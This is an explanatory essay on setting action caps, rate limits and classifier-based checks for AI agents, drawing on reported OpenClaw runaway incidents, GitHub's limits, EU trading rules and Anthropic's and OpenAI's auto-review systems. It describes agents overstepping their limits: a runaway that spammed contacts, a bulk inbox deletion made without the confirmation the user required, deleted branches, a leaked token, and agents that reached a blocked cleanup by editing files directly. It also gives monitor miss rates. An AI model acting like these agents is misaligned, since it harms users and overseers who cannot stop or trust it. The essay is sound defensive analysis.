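# Setting limits on how much an AI agent may do when its normal work comes in bursts

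## What an action cap is, and what happens when bursty work meets it

An action cap is a limit on how many actions an AI agent may take in a given period or in a single task. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, carries it out through other software, looks at the result and chooses the next. People use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to send email, manage calendars and check in for flights, as Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes. Each message, record change or deletion counts as one action. People cap these actions because an agent can repeat a mistake much faster than a person can notice it.

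Useful work does not arrive evenly. For example, an agent that keeps a company's customer records up to date changes a few records at a time on most days, as customers move house or switch plans. Then the company changes its prices, and the agent has 400 records to update at once. This is a burst, a short run of legitimate actions at a rate far above the agent's average.

The same agent might also misread a confirmation as an error and write the same records repeatedly. An agent that keeps taking unwanted actions, whether because of a loop, a mistake or an attack, is a runaway. Two well-publicized cases in February 2026 involved OpenClaw. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave the agent access to his messaging app, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts.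 Willison (2026) reproduces a post by a user who had told the agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete an inbox in bulk. The user could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

A cap trips when an agent reaches it and it takes effect. If the price change trips the cap, that is a false trip, because the work was legitimate. A missed runaway is one that does its damage before the cap trips or without tripping it. For any given way of counting, lowering the cap makes false trips more likely and raising it makes missed runaways worse, and the two errors are seldom equally harmful. The way of counting also matters, because some caps handle bursts much worse than others with the same average rate.

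### Counting by the clock

The simplest cap uses a fixed window of time, such as an hour. The operator allows a certain number of actions in each window, and the count returns to zero when a new window starts. Kahbazi, Balliauw and Anderson describe a limiter of this kind for Microsoft's web framework in *Rate limiting middleware in ASP.NET Core*.

Suppose the company allows its record agent 600 actions an hour, and the count resets on the hour. An agent stuck in a loop that attempts 300 writes a minute will reach the cap in two minutes. If the loop starts at 10:58, the agent makes 600 writes by 11:00, when the count resets, and another 600 by 11:02. So 1,200 bad writes go through in four minutes, under a cap that averages ten a minute. Apache APISIX, a project that makes software for managing web traffic, describes this boundary problem as a temporary doubling of the intended rate, and adds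 that fixed windows are still widely used because they are simple and take few resources to run.

The cap is just as arbitrary for legitimate bursts. If the price change starts at 10:50, in an hour when the agent has already made 250 changes, the cap trips with 50 records still to go. The same job started at 11:00 finishes. A shorter window would contain the loop, but a cap of ten actions a minute would make the price change take about forty minutes. The problem is that a single number sets both the largest permissible burst and the long-run rate, and bursty work needs a separate limit for each.

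*RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, warns that a client with a long window may spend most of its quota in a much shorter interval, and suggests adding a short window as well. One of its sample policies allows 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day.

A sliding window avoids the reset by always counting the last sixty minutes, whatever the clock shows. The loop that starts at 10:58 can make 600 writes and then no more until 11:58, when the oldest writes begin to drop out of the count. The exact version stores the time of every action. Desgats explains in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a very large number of websites, found this used too many resources and instead estimated the count from the totals for the previous and current periods. With a limit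 of 50 requests a minute, 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one, the estimate is 42 × 45/60 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. In a check on 400 million requests, the method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of them.

That figure comes from web traffic and may not carry over to an agent. The estimate assumes that the previous minute's requests came at a constant rate. If all 42 had come in the last ten seconds of that minute, the true count would be 60 and the cap should already have tripped. If they had come in the first ten seconds, the true count would be 18. A company that caps one agent can easily keep the exact log. But the cap is still a single number per window, so a runaway agent can use the whole hour's allowance in two minutes.

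### The token bucket

A token bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a minute. Each action uses one token, and the agent reaches its cap when the bucket is empty. Tokens that arrive when the bucket is full are lost. The refill rate *r* sets the long-run pace, and the capacity *b* is the burst allowance, which is how far the agent may run ahead of that pace after a quiet spell. Johnston (2026), in *Build 5 Rate Limiters with Redis*, prefers a sliding window for most web services but recommends the token bucket when you need to allow controlled bursts.

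A token bucket allows uneven activity while strictly limiting the average rate. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives an example in which the actions are packets of network data, and the bucket holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds. Three bursts of four packets, twelve milliseconds apart, all pass because the bucket has just enough time to refill between them. A sender that steadily sends one packet every millisecond fails on the sixth packet.

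The token bucket also guarantees that at most *b* + *rt* actions pass in any period of length *t*. During that period the agent can use only the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, at most *b*, and those that arrived in the meantime, at most *rt*. Wroclawski (1997), in *Controlled-Load Network*, wrote this bound into an internet standard as the condition that a sender's traffic must meet over all time periods. The bound holds regardless of what the agent is doing or why, which is a good part of a cap's appeal as a safety measure. However, it holds only if the agent cannot bypass the counter, and it limits only the number of actions, so a hundred deletions use the same number of tokens as a hundred postcode corrections.

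Suppose the record agent has a bucket with *r* = 10 a minute and *b* = 60, and it runs away at 300 attempts a minute. The bucket loses 300 tokens a minute and gains 10, a net loss of 290, so a full bucket is empty after 60/290 of a minute, or about 12 seconds. About 62 actions go through in that time, using the 60 saved tokens and two that arrived meanwhile. In general, an agent acting at a rate *M* greater than *r* empties a full bucket in *b*/(*M* − *r*) minutes, after taking *Mb*/(*M* − *r*) actions. The Tor Project's *Network background* gives this formula for bursts of network traffic.

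Twelve seconds is less time than anyone would need to reach a computer. But the formula also means that a slower runaway agent takes more actions before it trips the cap.

| Runaway's rate (actions a minute) | Time until a full bucket is empty | Actions before the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 seconds | 62 |
| 60 | 72 seconds | 72 |
| 20 | 6 minutes | 120 |
| 12 | 30 minutes | 360 |
| 9 | never | no limit (540 an hour) |

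A runaway agent that takes nine actions a minute stays under the refill rate, so it never empties the bucket or triggers the cap. It can make nearly 13,000 bad writes in a day.

If the agent works through the price change's 400 records at 300 a minute, the cap trips after 62 of them, as it did for the runaway. To let the whole job through at full speed, the company would need a burst allowance of about 387, but then a runaway at the same speed would also make 400 writes before the cap stopped it. No choice of *r* and *b* lets the cap distinguish between two runs of actions with the same timing.

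Operators can narrow the gap by combining limits. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a common pairing, in which a small bucket controls the peak rate and a larger one controls the average. A cap per task is a bucket that never refills (*r* = 0), and different kinds of action can have different caps. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, the documentation for a product that runs AI agents on software projects, gives a default maximum of one for an agent assigning work to another agent. It warns that one workflow could start three agents, each of which starts three more, with the number growing exponentially.

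### What happens after a trip

A tripped cap is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Wroclawski told the designers of network equipment not to assume that traffic over the limit was unusual or a sign of error, because in some parts of a network many packets would exceed it in normal operation. The harm from a false trip depends heavily on what the cap does next, which is usually one of four things.

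The mildest outcome is delay. The action waits in a queue until a token arrives, and the work finishes late but complete. GitHub goes further and prevents bursts of assignments by imposing a ten-second delay between assignments of work to an agent, which users cannot switch off.

Refusing requests leaves more to the agent. It receives an error, often with a time after which it may try again. A well-built agent waits and then resumes, but a badly built one may skip the refused records and report the job finished, or retry without pause. Polli and colleagues point out that throttling does not prevent a client from sending requests, so the service still has to handle the attempts.

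A third response is to pause the agent until a person has reviewed its activity. GitHub lets operators require a reviewer's approval for sensitive operations. A false trip takes up the reviewer's attention and delays the agent until the reviewer responds, but the reviewer can check whether the activity is a normal burst or a runaway before the agent takes any more actions.

The cap can also end the task. GitHub cancels a run if the user who triggered it has started too many within the window. If a cap ended the record agent's task in the middle of a price change, some customers would be on the new price and the rest on the old, and somebody would have to work out who had been changed.

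For calculating harm, these responses fall into two types. A throttle slows an agent that has reached its cap to the refill rate, either by delaying its actions or by refusing them and letting it retry later. A latch stops the agent until someone restarts it, either by pausing it for review or by ending the task. In the example above, after the first 62 actions, a throttle lets through another 600 every hour, while a latch lets through none.

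Suppose the cap trips at six in the evening and nobody looks until eight the next morning. If the agent was in a loop, the throttle has allowed about 8,400 more bad writes by then, while the latch has held the total at 62. If the agent was making the price change, the throttle has let it finish by about 6:34, while the latch has left 338 customers on the old price all night. Choosing between the two would be easy for anyone who knew at six which case it was.

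AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business on keeping agents within budget, recommends both throttling and cutoffs. Throttling handles sustained high use as the daily budget runs down, and a cutoff stops any single session that passes a separate per-session threshold. The aim is to slow heavy but normal traffic and stop runaway sessions, which works to the extent that the two differ in some quantity the operator can count. For instance, a daily limit of 1,000 writes would not affect the price change on an otherwise quiet day, but it would stop the overnight loop after about an hour and a half.

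### Three views and four questions

There are three main views on where to put the cap. One is that the operator should measure what the agent's legitimate work requires and set the cap just above that, raising it only when there is a reason to. GitHub's advice to start with conservative limits and increase them as needed fits this view. Another is that the operator should set the cap high, to guard against the worst cases, and focus on judging each action individually, so that a dangerous deletion is checked whether it is the agent's first action or its four-hundredth. A third view is that the cap should adjust to the work, rising for a price change that the company has announced and falling again afterwards.

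The choice among them depends on four questions. Can a count of actions distinguish a burst from a runaway, given that the two can look alike until the burst ends? How much harm do false trips and missed runaways cause in practice? If a person has to approve every cap increase, does the limit still hold, or does approval become a habit? Does competition push companies to raise their caps regardless of what they would prefer for safety reasons?

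## The case for tight caps set from measured use

An operator who knows what an agent's work normally requires has little reason to allow much more. The record agent makes perhaps a few dozen changes on a busy ordinary day. A larger allowance doesn't help with that work, but a fast loop will use all of it. If the company cuts an unused burst allowance from 400 writes to 60, a loop running at 300 writes a minute makes about 350 fewer bad writes, and no ordinary job finishes later.

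Not every job has to fit under such a cap, as long as the exceptions are few and a person decides them. It helps a great deal if somebody knows about them in advance. People at the company decide on a price change, for example, before the agent starts.

A cap also works without anyone having to diagnose what went wrong. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on agents that run computer networks, recommends budgets for tool calls, text and time partly because they create a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, hand over or roll back.

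Perhaps the best argument for starting low is that a cap set too low is easier to notice than one set too high. A cap that is too low trips during normal work, someone complains, and the operator raises it. The operator may not learn that a cap is too high until an agent runs out of control. This argument holds as long as a false trip causes little more than a delay.

### GitHub's limits and the European trading rule

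GitHub's product for running agents on software projects follows this approach closely. *Under the hood* (2026), an account of the product's security design, assumes that an agent will abuse even the channels it is allowed to use, for example by flooding a project with pointless bug reports. The agent therefore cannot write to the project directly. It files requests, and after it finishes, separate software counts them, checks them and carries them out. The operator might allow three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run.

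The defaults are lower still. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists limits of one new issue, one comment, one pull request, five calls to add labels and ten closed pull requests per run. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) states that defaults favor security over convenience, and it requires the software to reject the entire batch if an agent asks for more than its limit. Because the software counts the requests before it writes anything, a runaway agent that requests 500 comments posts none of them, whereas a token bucket would let the first *b* through. However, an agent with four good pull requests and a limit of three also has them all rejected. The method also suits only work that can wait until the end of the run.

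GitHub sets these defaults low for everybody rather than basing them on measured use, and it expects each operator to watch for cancelled runs and raise the limits that get in the way. *Safe Outputs* gives three as the default number of other workflows that an agent may start, while GitHub's page on rate limits gives one. For spending, though, GitHub suggests measuring a workflow's recent runs, five in its example, and using the cost of the most expensive one as a conservative cap.

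GitHub also leaves exceptions to people. GitHub's *AI Credits Specification* (2026) sets default caps of $10 a run and $50 a day for each workflow. It skips the daily cap when a person starts the run by hand, on the grounds that blocking a deliberate act would defeat its purpose. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding agent. When the agent reaches its limit, it asks the user to raise it and then continues from where it stopped, but an unattended run ends. Both arrangements treat a person's presence as a partial substitute for the limit. This is reasonable when the user watches the run, but less so when they start it and leave.

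European Union law imposes something similar on firms that trade by algorithm. RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU's main financial markets directive, MiFID II, requires these firms to control how many times a trading strategy has run. Under its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the system must shut itself off after a predetermined number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated staff member re-enables it. The standard's term for this is a throttle, but in the terms used here it is a latch. A firm may send a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorized it.

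The law lets firms set their own limits. A 2024 review of firms' controls, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, found that practice varied and was not always robust. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, followed it with non-binding guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Under the guidance, trading, risk and compliance staff should set the limits together, and a limit does not count as hard if the trading desk can override it alone. ESMA also expects firms to use quantitative data, write down their reasons, count how often each limit is triggered and revise the numbers periodically.

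When a firm splits a large order into many small ones, ESMA wants limits on the total as well as on each small order, partly to catch loops in the program that does the splitting. Similarly, a cap on each task doesn't limit an agent's total activity if the agent can start new tasks.

Trading suits this approach because a strategy that runs thousands of times a day soon builds up a long record. ESMA also accepts that the limit on repetitions may not be relevant to a strategy without a preset repeating pattern, provided the firm justifies leaving it out. Many agents also work without such a pattern.

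### Reading *r* and *b* off a log

Suppose the record agent's log for six successive minutes shows 0, 0, 30, 50, 10 and 0 actions. For any refill rate *r*, the operator can work out the smallest burst allowance that would have let all of this through. Let *S* be the number of tokens missing from the bucket, which starts full, so that *S* = 0. In each minute the agent spends *x* tokens and *r* new ones arrive, but the bucket cannot become more than full. The new value is therefore

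*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − *r*).

The bucket runs out if *S* ever exceeds *b*, so the smallest *b* that works is the peak of *S*. With *r* = 10, *S* takes the values 0, 0, 20, 60, 60 and 50, so the company needs a burst allowance of 60. Other refill rates give other pairs of *r* and *b*.

| Refill rate *r* (a minute) | Smallest sufficient *b* | Writes before a loop at 300 a minute trips the cap | Most actions in an hour (*b* + 60*r*) | Time to refill an empty bucket |
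|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 76 | 375 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 60 | 62 | 660 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | 43 | 1,240 | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 20 | 22 | 1,820 | 40 seconds |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 3,000 | none |

The last pair amounts to a plain limit of 50 actions a minute, since a bucket that holds nothing would let nothing through.

All five pairs fit the same work, so the operator can choose among them by comparing what a runaway agent could do under each. A small *b* is best for limiting a fast loop when the cap has a latch, while a small *r* is best for limiting a runaway too slow to trip the cap. The bound *b* + *rt* covers both cases, where *t* is the time until somebody notices the problem some other way.

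Raising the refill rate *r* from 5 to 10 actions a minute cuts the burst allowance by 15, so it reduces the bound only if somebody notices a runaway within three minutes. The break-even time is two minutes for a move from 10 to 30, and one minute for a move from 30 to 50. Hardly anyone notices a runaway that quickly. If an agent works unattended for 14 hours, the bound is 4,275 actions at *r* = 5 and 25,220 at *r* = 30. The operator should generally choose the lowest refill rate that the work can tolerate and accept the larger burst allowance that comes with it.

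*r* can't be very low, for two reasons. First, the bucket needs time to refill. At *r* = 5, a second burst of the same size ten minutes after the first would trip the cap. Second, *r* has to exceed the long-run average rate of actions. The six minutes above contain 90 actions, or 15 a minute. If that pattern repeated without a break at *r* = 10, *S* would end each cycle 30 higher than the last, and no finite bucket would be large enough. An operator should therefore run the calculation over weeks of records rather than one burst.

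Counts per minute can also understate how large the bucket needs to be. If the 30 actions came in the last second of their minute and the 50 in the first second of the next, the agent would make 80 almost at once and exceed a bucket of 60. An operator who has the exact time of each action can avoid this by updating *S* at every action, which means subtracting *r* times the minutes elapsed since the last one, replacing any negative result with zero, and then adding one. Logging each kind of action separately is also worthwhile, because an agent that updates hundreds of records but deletes only two or three a week can then have a generous cap on updates and a very small one on deletions.

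### How many past bursts a cap needs

The peak of *S* fits the largest burst on record, but the next burst may be larger. The likelihood of that depends on how many bursts the operator has seen.

Suppose the log contains *n* bursts, and the operator records the peak of *S* for each at a chosen *r*. If the next burst is of the same kind as the earlier ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when all the peaks are ranked by size. It exceeds the *k*-th smallest past peak only if it ranks among the top *n* + 1 − *k*, which has probability at most (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1). To keep the risk of a false trip at or below α for each burst, the operator sets *b* to the *k*-th smallest past peak, with *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

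With 99 past bursts and α = 5%, *k* is 95, so the cap is the 95th smallest. With 19 bursts, *k* is 19, so the cap is the largest on record. With 18, the formula also gives 19, but there is no 19th burst, so the log is too short to support a 5% limit. A 1% limit needs at least 99 bursts and a 0.1% limit at least 999. If an agent has one comparable burst a week, it takes a little over four months to collect 19 and about 19 years to collect 999. By the same reasoning, a cap at the highest of five recent runs, as in GitHub's example, leaves up to one chance in six that the next run will exceed it.

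Even these figures are averages over all the logs an operator might have collected. The largest of 19 bursts lies below the true 90th percentile with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. In that case, more than one burst in ten will exceed the cap, and the operator can't tell this from the log. Adding a margin above the largest burst helps, but nobody can calculate how much from the log alone, because it contains no bursts that large.

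The method also controls only false trips, not missed runaways. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tests a monitor that follows an agent's steps and warns when the task seems to be failing. Its alarm threshold is set from successful runs so that no more than 10% of them should trigger a false alarm. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, one configuration had 8.8% false alarms and caught 83.7% of failures, while another exceeded the target with 11.2% false alarms. But in 25 of the experiment's 48 runs, the monitor never raised an alarm. Successful tasks had reached the highest risk level so often that any threshold low enough to trigger an alarm would have exceeded the 10% limit. Similarly, if legitimate bursts are as large as most runaways, a cap set to keep false trips rare will stop almost no runaways.

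### Two published defaults

Some vendors calculate caps from use automatically. They differ in what they rank, which matters more than which percentile they choose.

Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* recommends limits for each endpoint, which is a function of a web service such as logging in or resetting a password. It takes each user session's highest ten-minute request rate from the last 24 hours and reports the levels that 50%, 90% and 99% of sessions stay below. It recalculates these levels through the day. This is close to the ranking of bursts described above, because each session contributes its own busiest period.

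Cloudflare requires at least 50 distinct sessions in a day before it recommends a limit. Fifty sessions are only enough to set a cap that a normal session has about a 2% (one in 51) chance of exceeding, so their 99th percentile is in effect the largest session recorded. Cloudflare advises against using any single percentile, because outliers may cause false trips, and recommends an overall figure that accounts for variation between sessions. When it has low confidence in that figure, it tells operators to log violations for a while before blocking anything.

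Akto's *Dynamic Agent Rate Limiting* describes a product for AI agents. By default, it learns from two days of use, counts requests over a sliding five-minute window, and sets the limit 20% above the 75th percentile. Akto explains the percentile as the requests made by 75% of users or agents, so it ranks users or agents rather than bursts. About a quarter of them are therefore above that level, and the extra 20% has to cover their use.

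Suppose three-quarters of the agents using a tool never make more than 40 calls in five minutes. Akto's default cap is then 48. An agent whose regular job takes 100 calls will exceed it every time, however often it has done the job without harm. An operator can fix this, since Akto offers a monitoring mode and notes that a higher percentile allows more bursting. But the default seems better suited to sharing a service fairly among many similar users than to finding the normal range of one agent's work.

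| | Cloudflare | Akto |
|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | Each session's highest rate | Users or agents |
| Period of counting | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Record used | Last 24 hours | 2 days |
| Level | Overall recommendation, with 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles shown | 75th percentile plus 20% |

Neither default would suit the record agent. A single agent will not produce 50 sessions a day unless each of its small jobs counts as one, and one or two days of measured use will rarely include a price change. A cap set from two quiet days would allow only a few writes every five minutes, and a price change would reach it almost immediately.

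### Budgets fitted to harmless tasks

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how much useful work an agent loses under a measured cap. They were defending against attacks that run up an agent's bill, so they capped model tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes and that its user pays for. These are unrelated to the tokens in a bucket. In their system, trusted software outside the agent divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each one a single budget, which works like a bucket that never refills. The agent may plan and retry freely within a subtask, but no retry, restart or change of name brings a new budget.

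To set the budgets, Chen and colleagues ran the agent on harmless training tasks and calculated the smallest starting credit that would have let each subtask finish. This is the same idea as the peak of *S*, except that the software also reserves the maximum credit each call could use before making it. They took the largest starting credit from each task and used the 95th percentile of these values as a baseline. They then checked the baseline against tasks left out of its calculation, adjusted it by the *k*-th smallest difference, with *k* from the formula above and α = 5%, and added a 2% margin. They note that the adjustment is empirical and has no formal guarantee.

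Small samples constrained the method. The paper's airline tasks included 23 for training, which gives *k* = 23, so the most demanding task set the adjustment. A training task that the agent failed to complete counted as infinitely demanding, so one such failure would have left the airline agent with no budget. A small mock category had three training tasks, which gives *k* = 4. The rule yields no budget in that case, but the paper still reports results for the category. Every run also had fixed caps of 100 model calls and 400 tool calls, whatever the kind of task.

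The controls did not noticeably harm ordinary work on 127 harmless test tasks, also from τ²-bench. An agent using Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of the tasks with or without the controls, and one using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 86% with them and 83% without. The agents without controls had the same subtasks, tools and deadlines. Results for single categories ranged from a loss of five points to a gain of ten, but the airline test had only 20 tasks, so ten points there is two tasks. It is less clear how often a budget tripped on ordinary work, because these figures include interrupted subtasks that the system rescued.

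Chen and colleagues then attacked the agents in three ways. The table gives their results for Qwen.

| Attack | Model tokens saved at the heaviest level | Success at the heaviest level, with and without controls | Success with and without the recovery pool, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk text that stays in the agent's context | 22.5% | 43% and 57% | 58% and 21% |
| Oversized results from tools | 76.9% | 3 points lower with controls | 64% and 23% |
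| False error messages | 5.1% | 48% and 43% | 55% and 31% |

Under the heaviest junk-text attack, a tight budget reduced the share of tasks the agent finished from 57% to 43%. The agent was still doing the customer's work, but the attack added an average of about 62,000 model tokens per task. Whether the budget is a good trade depends on how the value of a completed task compares with the cost of that extra text.

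The false error messages come closest to causing a runaway in the sense used here because they prompt the agent to retry, and the controls saved the least against them. But the attack sent at most four errors per task, so it never produced a long loop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that measured budgets are compatible with ordinary work, but much weaker evidence of how well they stop loops.

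The recovery pool is the part of the system that operators of other agents could most usefully copy. It holds 10% of a run's total budget, is shared by all subtasks, and allows at most three attempts. When a subtask runs out of budget, the software freezes it, checks the business's own records to see which operations took effect, and restarts the agent with a fresh context that leaves out the suspect material. Nothing refills the pool, because if subtasks got a new allowance each time they ran out, an attacker could make them run out on purpose to get more. Because the pool comes out of the total budget, it doesn't raise the run's upper limit.

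The attacked agents completed 21% to 31% of their tasks without the pool and 55% to 64% with it, using less than 40% of the pool on average. Some of the gain probably comes from the clean restart rather than the extra budget, since in the first attack the junk text had used up the budget. Even so, a cap that simply ends the task stops some work that the agent could have finished, and a small reserve fixed in advance can recover much of that loss without waiting for a person.

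A reserve of a tenth can cover a job that slightly overruns its budget, but not the price change, which needs more than six times what a bucket of 60 allows.

### Work that has no record

The main weakness of measured caps is that new kinds of work have no baseline. The first time the company changes its prices, there are no comparable bursts for the formula to rank. The second time, there is only one earlier burst, and the chance that the new one exceeds it may be as high as one in two. If the company has grown from 400 customers to 520 in between, even those two bursts are not really comparable. The formula assumes that the next burst will resemble earlier ones, and its result looks equally precise when that assumption is wrong.

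A cap also distorts the record. If a bucket of 60 trips in every large job, the log will show no peak above 60, and an operator who recalibrates from it will conclude that 60 is about right. Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating an interrupted run only as a lower bound on what the work needed. An unnoticed slow runaway can cause the opposite error by making the legitimate work look larger than it was.

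Those who use measured caps have several ways to set the first one. RTS 6's article on *Controlled deployment of algorithms* requires a trading firm to set limits before it deploys a new algorithm, so the first numbers have to come from judgment or tests. GitHub advises estimating the cost of a new or substantially changed workflow from price lists, then checking the estimate after a representative run. Cloudflare's logging period gathers real data but blocks nothing while it runs. A baseline that moves with the work would help with gradual growth but would do little for a job that is six times the usual size on its first day.

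For the rest, the operator has to rely on the person who grants exceptions. If the agent has a narrow job, that person sees few requests and can give each one some attention. With a general assistant such as OpenClaw, which might sort an inbox one day and plan a trip the next, a large share of bursts will be the first of their kind, and the approver would see requests constantly. Tight caps can still make sense for such an agent on actions it rarely needs to take in bulk. An operator could have set a limit of ten deletions an hour without any statistics, and that limit, enforced outside the agent, would probably have saved most of the inbox that OpenClaw deleted.

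## The case for high ceilings, with each action judged on its own

A limit of ten deletions an hour would still have let OpenClaw delete the ten most important messages in the inbox. An agent can destroy a company's main database with one command, while a price change can take 400 harmless writes. If harm depends mainly on what an action does, the operator should check each risky action before it runs and set the volume cap high enough that only a catastrophe would reach it.

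Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents went too far, and described some of them in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a software project. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Mistakes like these take only one or a few actions, so a cap high enough to allow useful work would not have prevented them.

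*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) also argues, from experience with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that frequent stops make agents less safe. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must ask the user before doing anything outside it. The paper says that a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to get permission for a routine web request. Frustrated users turn the restrictions off, or write exceptions so broad that they restrict very little. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything a program can do.

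Trębacz and colleagues discuss requests for approval, not action caps, but a cap that keeps tripping during normal work would annoy people in much the same way. The argument for starting low depends on operators raising a cap a little after each complaint, but some would probably remove it instead.

### How auto mode judges an action

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. Most actions skip the check. The agent can read and search files freely because this changes nothing, and it can edit files in the project's folder because the user can review and undo those edits. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks each action before it runs. This includes operating system commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

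The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it doesn't, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons step by step and gives the final answer. This slower check therefore runs only on the few actions that look suspicious.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. Otherwise the agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and instructions planted in a web page could reach the classifier directly. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked some that users had plainly asked for. Neither the number of actions nor the command itself shows whether a deletion is a disaster or exactly what the user wanted.

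### How often the check is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on real actions by its employees' agents, a small set of real "overeager" actions, and synthetic attempts to leak data. In an overeager action, an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorized.

| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
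| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks and more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, a user's request to clean up a pull request does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

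The classifier did much worse on harder tasks. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between this figure and Anthropic's to the different workload. One cause of the misses was that 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. When the usual command for a cleanup job was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing the underlying files directly.

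Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the result does not update the 17% miss rate for overeager actions. In another test, the classifier blocked far more planted dangerous commands than 1,053 paid human testers did.

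The evidence closest to actual harm comes from ordinary use in May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. The model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

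This was not a controlled experiment, so people may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged one kind of session more readily than the other. Still, the gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic examined. This is fairly good evidence that an automatic check can do at least as well as users clicking through prompts, but it does not show how either would compare with an action cap.

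### Counting refusals

Auto mode still counts blocked actions. If the classifier blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, adds that users can't change these numbers and that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar rule in Codex, which interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

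These counters count only the actions the classifier refuses. If an agent makes 400 price changes and the classifier accepts them all, the count stays at zero, so the burst needs no allowance. The counters also don't depend on speed, so three refusals in a row stop a runaway agent even if it acts too slowly to empty a token bucket.

How many actions a runaway takes before it trips this kind of cap depends on how many of them the classifier recognizes as bad. Suppose the classifier blocks each bad action with probability *d*, independently of the others. The average number of attempts to reach three blocks in a row is (1 − *d*³)/((1 − *d*)*d*³). The limit of twenty blocks in total lowers this average when *d* is small. The table accounts for both limits.

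| Share of bad actions blocked | Average attempts before the trip | Average bad actions that go through |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 4 | fewer than 1 |
| 50% | 14 | 7 |
| 30% | 40 | 28 |
| 10% | 187 | 168 |
| 0% | never | no limit |

If the classifier catches 83% of overeager actions, as Anthropic's figures imply, it does much better than a token bucket of 60, but if it catches only 10%, it does worse. The actions in a runaway loop are often nearly identical, so the classifier is likely to treat them alike. It may stop the loop at the third attempt or let the whole loop through.

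How often a limit wrongly stops an agent also depends on the classifier. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, a legitimate agent reaches twenty blocks after about 5,000 actions on average, so Anthropic's limit on total blocks loosely caps the length of a session. OpenAI avoids this by counting refusals only within the last fifty reviews, so old ones drop out.

A false block does little harm, since the agent receives a refusal and usually finds another way. Trębacz and colleagues describe a sample of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

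A refusal counter fails when the classifier blocks good and bad actions equally often. In tests by Ji and colleagues, of the actions that reached the classifier, it blocked about 30% of those that exceeded the user's authority and 32% of those that didn't. At those rates, an agent doing legitimate work would trip the counter slightly sooner than a runaway agent. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and the classifier has changed since, but an agent on an unfamiliar job may well face ambiguous instructions.

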